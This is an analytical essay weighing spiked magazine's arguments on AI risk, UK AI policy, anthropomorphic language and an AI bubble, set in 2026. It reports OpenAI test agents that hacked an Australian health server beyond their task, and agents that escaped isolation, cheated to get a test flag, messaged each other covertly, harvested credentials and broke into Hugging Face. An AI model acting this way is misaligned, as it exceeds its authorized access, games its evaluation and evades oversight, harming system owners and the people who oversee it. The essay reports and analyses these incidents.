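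Climate scientists use "tipping point" for a threshold after which a change reinforces itself, and recursive self-improvement is a claim of the same form. Suppose each generation of AI helps to build the next. Progress levels off if each gain is half the size of the last, because gains of 1, ½, ¼ and so on never add up to more than 2. It accelerates if each gain is larger than the last. Which is closer to the truth depends on whether the remaining problems get harder faster than the machines get better at solving them. The directors did not claim to know. Orlowski would need an argument about those rates to show that the metaphor is wrong.

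### Emergency politics and a new bureaucracy

The charge that ministers are bypassing debate is weak so far. Burnham made his announcement in answer to MPs, and Byrne noted that the guardrails echoed a report he and his colleagues had given the House a fortnight earlier. The parliamentary website Parallel Parliament (2025) records a debate on AI safety among MPs in December 2025, and Parallel Parliament (2026) records one in the Lords in January 2026, in which a peer implored ministers to protect humanity from extinction. Neither debate was binding, but Parliament was discussing the subject openly.

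There was also no emergency law to scrutinise. The bill Burnham announced was a general one on cyber security, and it still had to pass through Parliament. Ministers were trying hard to avoid legislation. *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) reported that Narayan had refused at the Labour Party conference in September to "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". He claimed that Britain had in effect already banned superintelligence, since it lacked the data centres and its copyright law made training such models illegal. John Buyers, a lawyer at the firm CMS, thought this overstated, because a developer who copies protected work risks a lawsuit from its owners but usually not a criminal charge.

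Orlowski's worry has a precedent. In June 2019 the House of Commons approved Britain's Net Zero target after about ninety minutes of debate and without a vote, although the target would shape energy policy for thirty years. A Manchester Compact could reach MPs in much the same way, as a promise ministers had already made abroad. If it does, his warning will deserve consideration, however dangerous one thinks AI is.

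His prediction of a new bureaucracy is harder to dismiss than Burnham's plans suggest. Burnham proposed an agreement and a set of standards, not a new international body. But in 2023 Sunak openly modelled a panel of AI experts on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which governments set up in 1988 to assess the science. Governments then signed a climate treaty in 1992, and the annual conferences began in 1995. AI diplomacy could develop the same way.

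Governments also have a reason other than vanity to negotiate, because a country's own laws can't protect it from a dangerous system built elsewhere. The climate comparison counts against AI warnings only for readers who, like spiked's writers, already think climate policy is a costly mistake. Readers who think the climate scientists were right may see the comparison as a reason to heed AI warnings.

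Burnham's sources of advice support a theory of capture better than the grants of 2023 do. On the Saturday before the hearing, he spoke to Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and Demis Hassabis, the chair of Google DeepMind. He told MPs that people in the laboratories had said intervention was needed. He also wanted developers to "concentrate these models in the hands of good actors", a policy that would suit companies that keep their models private and hurt rivals that publish theirs for anyone to run. An industry that helps to define who counts as a good actor has an obvious interest in the definition. Its warnings may still be true, but that interest is a reason for ministers to rely on their own testers.

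### Whether doubters pay a price

In 2023 a "Whitehall insider" told Orlowski that anyone who questioned the prevailing story would have no career in Westminster. In 2026 Orlowski wrote that panic was the only "politically correct opinion" on AI.

Many people have expressed other opinions. On the day of Sunak's speech, Lionel Tarassenko, a professor of engineering who joined the House of Lords the following year, warned in the University of Oxford's *Oxford AI experts respond to PM Rishi Sunak speech* (2023) that extrapolation often does no better than chance. Experts quoted in Computer Weekly's *Sunak sets scene for upcoming AI Safety Summit* objected that speculative catastrophes were drawing attention away from harms that AI was already causing. Prospect, the Spectator and The Intercept all ran sceptical essays in 2026. In September of that year, Constantin reported in *Trump waves off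 AI extinction fears, EU wants global rules* (2026) that President Trump had no concerns about extinction. Days later, Trump called such fears a "hoax".

None of these people depended on a British permanent secretary for promotion, so their cases do not quite test the insider's claim. Narayan's case is a closer test. On 1 October 2026 he complained of too much "doomerism" in Westminster and called for a middle way between that and "boomerism" (PoliticsHome, *There Is Too Much Westminster 'Doomerism' About Artificial Intelligence, Says AI Minister*, 2026). He was still in his job two months later, but by then he was telling reporters that he was worried about the risk of human extinction (Lynch, *AI minister says he's worried about risk of human extinction*, 2026).

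Narayan had never been much of a sceptic, though Orlowski could take this as a sceptic giving way to pressure. Three days before the "doomerism" remark, Narayan urged governments to prepare for AI threats, according to *U.K.'s AI lead calls for countries to 'harden and build defenses'* (Ahmed, 2026). The news had also changed. Burnham said that organisations had reported more AI-assisted cyberattacks in November than in the previous six months together. Neither one minister's case nor an anonymous quotation from 2023 is enough to establish what happens to junior officials who express doubts in private.

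Some of the pressure in 2026 came from outside the policy elite. Orlowski himself cites Sarah Vine, a Daily Mail columnist, who attacked Burnham for being too relaxed and called him "an Amstrad prime minister in an AI age". The theory that fear of AI is a badge of high status does not easily explain why a columnist at a popular newspaper was more frightened than the prime minister.

### Regulation and free speech

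In June 2023, ten days before the European Parliament voted for its version of the EU's AI Act, Lewis complained that legislation would shackle people. The capture theory fits the Act badly, because the European Commission proposed it in April 2021, nineteen months before ChatGPT, and most of its duties concern present uses of AI in areas such as hiring, credit and policing. A case against the Act has to be about its costs and the useful products that companies never launch because of the paperwork. Spiked could build that case on its belief in economic growth, but its talk of apocalyptic panic adds little to it.

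On free speech, Orlowski's 2023 article complains about ridicule and careers but does not mention censorship. The magazine's opposition to the Online Safety Act 2023 is more relevant to AI. That law requires online platforms to deal with illegal content and to protect children from harmful material, and spiked has attacked it for years as a threat to lawful speech. Chatbots now raise the same problem. In the Parallel Parliament's *Oral Answers to Questions* (2026), Narayan tells MPs in May that new powers allow ministers to bring unregulated chatbots under rules on illegal content. A developer cannot foresee every answer a model will give, so the safest course for a company that fears a fine is to make the model refuse whole subjects, and adults then lose access to legal information. Supporters of the powers can reply that the content is already unlawful and that chatbots should follow the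 same rules as websites.

Sunak wanted his institute to examine "bias and misinformation" as well as extreme risks, which might have started a second dispute with spiked, a regular critic of officials who judge what counts as misinformation. But when Labour ministers renamed the institute in February 2025, they narrowed its work to serious security risks and said that it would not focus on freedom of speech. A government worried about losing control of AI has less reason to police the political content of AI output, so on this point a free-speech magazine has more to fear from an agenda that includes misinformation than from one focused on catastrophe.

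## The argument that AI is not intelligent and the boom is a bubble

Orlowski's complaint about Westminster assumes that ministers have little to fear. In 2026, spiked published two arguments for that assumption. Lewis argued in October that people mistake computation for thought, and Orlowski argued in January that the products work too badly to repay the money spent on them. The two claims are independent, because whether a machine has a mind does not determine whether it makes money.

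### Words that imply a mind

Writing in spiked on 4 October 2026, Lewis objected to people saying that AI "thinks", "learns" and "hallucinates", or that agents have "goals", when nobody has shown that any machine understands or wants anything. He accepts metaphor in ordinary talk, such as saying that a chess program "wants" to protect its queen. He thinks it becomes a problem when people forget that they are using a metaphor and begin to fear the mind they have imagined.

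Lewis takes his remedy from the linguist Emily Bender and the computing researcher Nanna Inie, who want writers to describe what software does and to name the people who build and use it. A hallucination becomes an "unsupported output", and a goal becomes a "success condition" that engineers have specified.

Some people who know the technology well agree with him. When an OpenAI agent broke into another company's systems in July, the Science Media Centre published a comment from Albert Zomaya, a computer scientist at the University of Sydney, who disliked the phrase "going rogue" because it suggests the system had developed a motive of its own. Willison (2024) posted a passage on his blog that called AI the most anthropomorphised technology in history and added that such language makes people feel there is nothing they can do about it.

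Lewis also cites the 1955 proposal for the Dartmouth workshop, which helped to found the field. It described machines that could "simulate" intelligence, and he infers that the founders did not equate simulating an ability with having it. But they also defined their problem as making a machine behave in ways that people would call intelligent in a human. A machine could do that without any inner life, so the history gives no reason to expect machines without minds to be weak.

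Whether simulating an ability amounts to having it depends on the ability. The philosopher John Searle pointed out in *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980) that a computer model of a rainstorm leaves nobody wet. A program that simulates addition, however, does add. Simulated grief may well not be real grief, but a program that finds a flaw in a website has really found it, because the flaw gives access to the server whether a person or a program discovered it.

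James Dixon made the argument about art in spiked in June 2026. He said that people write poems because something in them demands expression, while a model predicts words, and that "fluent simulation is not evidence of interior life". He then asked ChatGPT whether it longed to create art, and quoted its denial as coming "from the horse's mouth". But by his own reasoning, what a model says about its feelings is not evidence of whether it has them, and that includes ChatGPT's denial.

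### The hacks in Australia and at Hugging Face

Lewis's main example is an OpenAI agent's hack of an Australian health website, which he calls "a serious breach". The Financial Times had described agents as bots that perform complex tasks "independently based on human instructions", which Lewis sees as a contradiction. He argues that if the agent was following instructions, it had not broken free of anybody, and the blame lies with human "stupidity", possibly poor software engineering and weak security on the website.

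Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament. In the early hours of 19 June, Australian time, OpenAI was testing an agent that ran on an internal model without the usual safeguards of its public products, and had asked it to research medical spending. The agent tried and failed to get non-public data from one government health body, then turned to a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, the national health insurance system. There it found a way to run commands on the server without an account or password. It read parts of some internal files and created a small test file. OpenAI found no sign that the agent had reached patients' records.

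Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised to an Australian parliamentary inquiry on 6 October and said the company's models had accessed government websites "in ways they were not directed to" (Bot Mutiny, *OpenAI's Kwon Apologizes to Australia's AI Inquiry*, 2026). His evidence also helps Lewis, because he called the breaches "not super sophisticated" (Pearlman, *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches*, 2026) and advised Australian organisations to spend more on protecting their websites.

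The July break-in was larger. Engineers at Hugging Face, an American company that hosts AI models and datasets, noticed an intruder in their systems that month. The company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported that an autonomous agent system had driven the attack "end to end". The engineers used AI to work through more than 17,000 recorded events, but when the disclosure was published they did not yet know whose agents were responsible.

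The agents belonged to OpenAI, whose *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains how the attack happened. The company was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws. It had relaxed their safeguards but cut them off from the internet and, in most cases, from one another. The test had 898 problems, 198 of which none of its models had ever solved. Agents stuck on these problems left messages for other agents in a shared software store, found a route to the internet and began searching other companies' systems for the answers. One agent wrote in its reasoning that the attack was "potentially outside intended scope", but the attack continued, and the agents eventually ran their own code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers.

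### Harm without a mind

The Financial Times sentence does not contradict itself, because "human instructions" refers to the task and "independently" to the steps an agent takes to complete it. In both cases, OpenAI's staff chose the task but did not choose the break-ins or know about them at the time.

Retelling the story in the language Lewis recommends is a good way to test his argument. OpenAI ran a program to obtain some statistics. The program issued a series of commands, some of which gave it access to a government server that nobody had authorised it to enter. This version contains no anthropomorphism, and Australia still has the same problem. Omohundro's chess-playing robot, from the argument about instrumental convergence, would also resist shutdown without wanting anything in the human sense.

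Lewis's translation of "goal" as "success condition" works less well. In the Hugging Face case, the engineers' success condition was a hidden string of text called a flag. Most of the agents had already obtained it by cheating, but they carried on for days because some had read online that the test would also check how they had found it. OpenAI's version of the test made no such check, so the further break-ins did not improve their scores. Other agents stopped working on their own problems and collected passwords and access that might be useful to the group. Engineers had not specified what all this activity aimed at. People who warn about AI use "goal" to describe this gap between what developers ask for and what a system ends up pursuing, and "success condition" hides it.

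### Who is responsible

Lewis has a stronger case when he says that loose language lets people escape responsibility. In ABC News' *'Extreme concern': OpenAI agent hacked Australian public health website, prime minister says* (2026), an OpenAI spokesperson said, "Our models took actions we did not intend," which attributes the actions to the models and only intentions to the company. Anthony Albanese, the Australian prime minister, told reporters that the agent "didn't accept no for an answer", as if it were a person.

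Without the personalities attributed to the AI, these incidents are a series of human decisions. OpenAI's managers tested powerful models with weaker safeguards than customers get. One of their training runs rewarded models for increasingly elaborate cheating. In late May, an internal team saw agents leaving one another messages and reaching the internet, but the leaders who handled a related incident in July did not understand what had been happening. In the Australian case, OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, but the company waited another four weeks before emailing the Australian government, at an inbox meant for tips from the public. Kwon agreed at the hearing that the breach might have gone undiscovered without that email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026).

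Like Lewis, Rajesh Veeraraghavan of Georgetown University held OpenAI responsible, but he did not draw Lewis's conclusion. He told Hall, in *OpenAI’s agent hacking Australia is a warning for governments everywhere*, that the company should answer for the breach even if the "intent" was unclear. A company can be responsible for an AI system that is out of control, just as a dog's owner is responsible when the dog gets out of control and bites a child.

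Holding the people who build these systems responsible also favours regulation, which Lewis opposed in 2023. If they are to blame for what the systems do, legislators have a reason to impose duties and penalties on them. OpenAI and Anthropic told the Australian inquiry that they would welcome a law requiring companies to report such incidents.

### The evidence for a bubble

In *2026 will be the year the AI bubble bursts*, published on 2 January, Orlowski (2026) called AI and "apocalyptic climate change" the two great faiths of the elites. He wrote that the bubble would "almost certainly burst" by the end of the year. His evidence, which varies in quality, consisted of embarrassing failures, survey results and suspicious finance.

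Orlowski's explanation for one of the failures was later confirmed. West Midlands Police had helped to keep Israeli fans of Maccabi Tel Aviv away from a match in Birmingham, relying on a report that mentioned trouble at a game that never took place. Orlowski blamed AI. Less than two weeks later, the force's chief constable, who had told MPs otherwise, admitted that Microsoft's Copilot had generated the reference to the game.

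Orlowski's figures need more care. He cites a "survey" by Carnegie Mellon University in which agents failed 65 to 70 per cent of office tasks. The source appears to be *TheAgentCompany* (2024), by Frank Xu and colleagues, which is a test, not a survey. It gave agents 175 jobs in an imitation software company, such as writing code and messaging simulated colleagues. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro did best in the 2025 results, completing about 30 per cent. That was a fair picture of agents in the spring of 2025, but it was already out of date when Orlowski used it to predict 2026. The 59 per cent error rate in clinical use that he cited in 2023 is even more out of date, because developers have replaced that year's models several times.

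He also writes that three out of four AI projects failed in an IBM survey of 2,000 businesses. In that survey, from 2025, chief executives said that about a quarter of their AI projects had delivered the return they expected. "Failed" is too strong, because a project can return less than expected and still be worth having. Even so, the result is awkward for an industry that was promising a revolution in productivity.

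The circular deals are real. In September 2025 the chipmaker Nvidia announced that it would invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI, which planned to fill its data centres with Nvidia's chips. When a supplier's investment comes back as sales, demand looks stronger than it is, and both companies are exposed if it falls. Orlowski is less careful when he lists Masayoshi Son of SoftBank among the fleeing investors who dumped Nvidia shares. SoftBank sold its shares partly to pay for its investment in OpenAI, which increased its bet on AI.

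### The forecasts against the record

Results in 2026 weakened Orlowski's case about what AI can do. He had mocked GPT-5, OpenAI's main model of August 2025, for failing at basic arithmetic and logic puzzles. The Dutch historian Rutger Bregman (2026) noted in *Yes, you should panic about AI* that OpenAI has since published more than 700 papers with solutions to hundreds of open problems in mathematics. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) reported in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!* that in November 2026 an AI system settled a long-open question about the limits of quantum computers. Lewis can reply that no machine understood these proofs, but the proofs are still correct.

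The Remote Labor Index is a better test of Orlowski's claim than mathematics because it is closer to office work. Mazeika and colleagues (2025) took real projects that freelancers had done for pay, gave them to AI agents and counted how often the result was at least as good as the professional's. The best agent managed 2.5 per cent in October 2025. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Anthropic reported 41.3 per cent for its new Fable model thirteen months later. Two other leading models scored about 21 per cent, and even Fable fell short of the professional on most projects. An employer could still not hand over such work unchecked, but the best score rose sixteenfold in about a year, which makes it hard to call the technology a delusion.

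Bregman agreed with the sceptics until he went back over their predictions and found that they had been wrong about nearly everything. He cites Dan Luu, an engineer who checked 26 predictions by the critic Ed Zitron and judged all but one of them false. Zitron thought Google's aim of 500 million users for Gemini was absurd, but Gemini had 750 million a year later. Bregman contrasts Zitron with Daniel Kokotajlo, who wrote in 2021 that by 2026 AI agents would be browsing the web and carrying out tasks on their own.

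Bregman's comparison is not quite fair, because he sets one sceptic with a very bad record against one forecaster with a very good one. A proper test would collect everyone's forecasts from the same date. Being right about what AI can do also doesn't necessarily make someone right that it will kill people. But these objections don't help spiked's writers much, since their own predictions about AI's abilities have been no better than Zitron's. In May 2024, for example, Orlowski was telling readers that AI kept getting dumber.

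Lewis lists "self-improvement" among the phrases that lead to "delirious predictions", but AI's contribution to improving AI models can be measured without assuming that the machines have ambitions. Bregman also cites an investigation of Anthropic by METR, an independent research group, which concluded that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before and that roughly 80 per cent of the speed-up came from AI.

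Orlowski's scorn for AI's reliability holds up better. The testing firm Artificial Analysis takes the questions a model fails to answer correctly and measures how often it gave a wrong answer instead of declining to answer. In November 2026 the rate was 59 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 4 per cent for one of Google's Gemini 4 models. The fault is therefore not inherent in the technology, but users of some leading products still have to watch for it.

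No market crash had come by early December 2026, though technology shares had fallen somewhat in the autumn. In its late-November financial stability report, the Bank of England still said share prices looked "stretched" on some measures, which it could hardly have said after a crash. The largest cloud companies were on course to borrow more than $300 billion through bonds over the year. Unless the market collapses in the last weeks of December, Orlowski's forecast has failed.

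Orlowski's diagnosis has held up better than his timing. The Bank called AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque", and warned that trouble in one part of it could spread. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (2026), Jason Furman, the Harvard economist Orlowski quoted in January, described the signs of productivity gains from AI as "debatable and not large". Orlowski had used Furman's work to argue that the AI bubble accounted for almost all American growth in the first half of 2025, but Furman now estimated that building data centres had raised the country's output by only about 0.3 per cent so far, because most of the money goes on imports. An economy that has gained so little from the boom should have less to lose from its end, although a fall in share prices would still hurt.

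Orlowski treats the financial argument and the technical one as a single case, but investors can lose money on a technology that works. Investors in internet companies lost fortunes after March 2000, when the Nasdaq share index began a fall of more than three-quarters, yet the internet went on to change most people's lives. Orlowski himself gives a reason why AI might repeat this pattern when he praises DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, for building a good model at a fraction of the American cost. If good models become cheap, the companies that paid the most for theirs may never get their money back, but the public will still have the technology.

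### Differences among spiked's writers

Lewis and Orlowski agree that AI has no mind and that elites are irrational about it, but they disagree about what the elites get wrong. Lewis thinks they are too fearful. In *Will AI redefine what it means to be human?* (2024), he wrote that nothing exemplifies "our anti-human age" better than the dread of AI, and in 2023 he hoped the technology would help people overcome their present limits. Orlowski thinks elites also hope for too much from AI. His January article mocks Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, for expecting AI to end a decade of slow growth, and refers to "the AI delusion". Eleven months later, in spiked, he mocked Burnham for expecting AI to escape human control.

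Orlowski's two complaints are consistent, because people who place their hopes in AI and people who fear it both assume that very capable machines are on the way. His view is harder to reconcile with Lewis's. Lewis opposes regulation because it would deprive people of something valuable, but if Orlowski is right, they would lose little. Patrick Hayes's defence of data centres against green campaigners has the same problem, since Orlowski thinks a bubble is funding the centres.

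The cultural pieces take a third attitude, crediting AI with some power to fool or influence people. Dixon says he doesn't mean to belittle AI and admits that its poems might fool him. Lauren Smith, attacking Grok's "AI girlfriend", grants it a good deal of power over its users. Lewis has argued since 2023 that technology never acts on a passive society, so he would presumably blame the company that built it and the men who talk to it.
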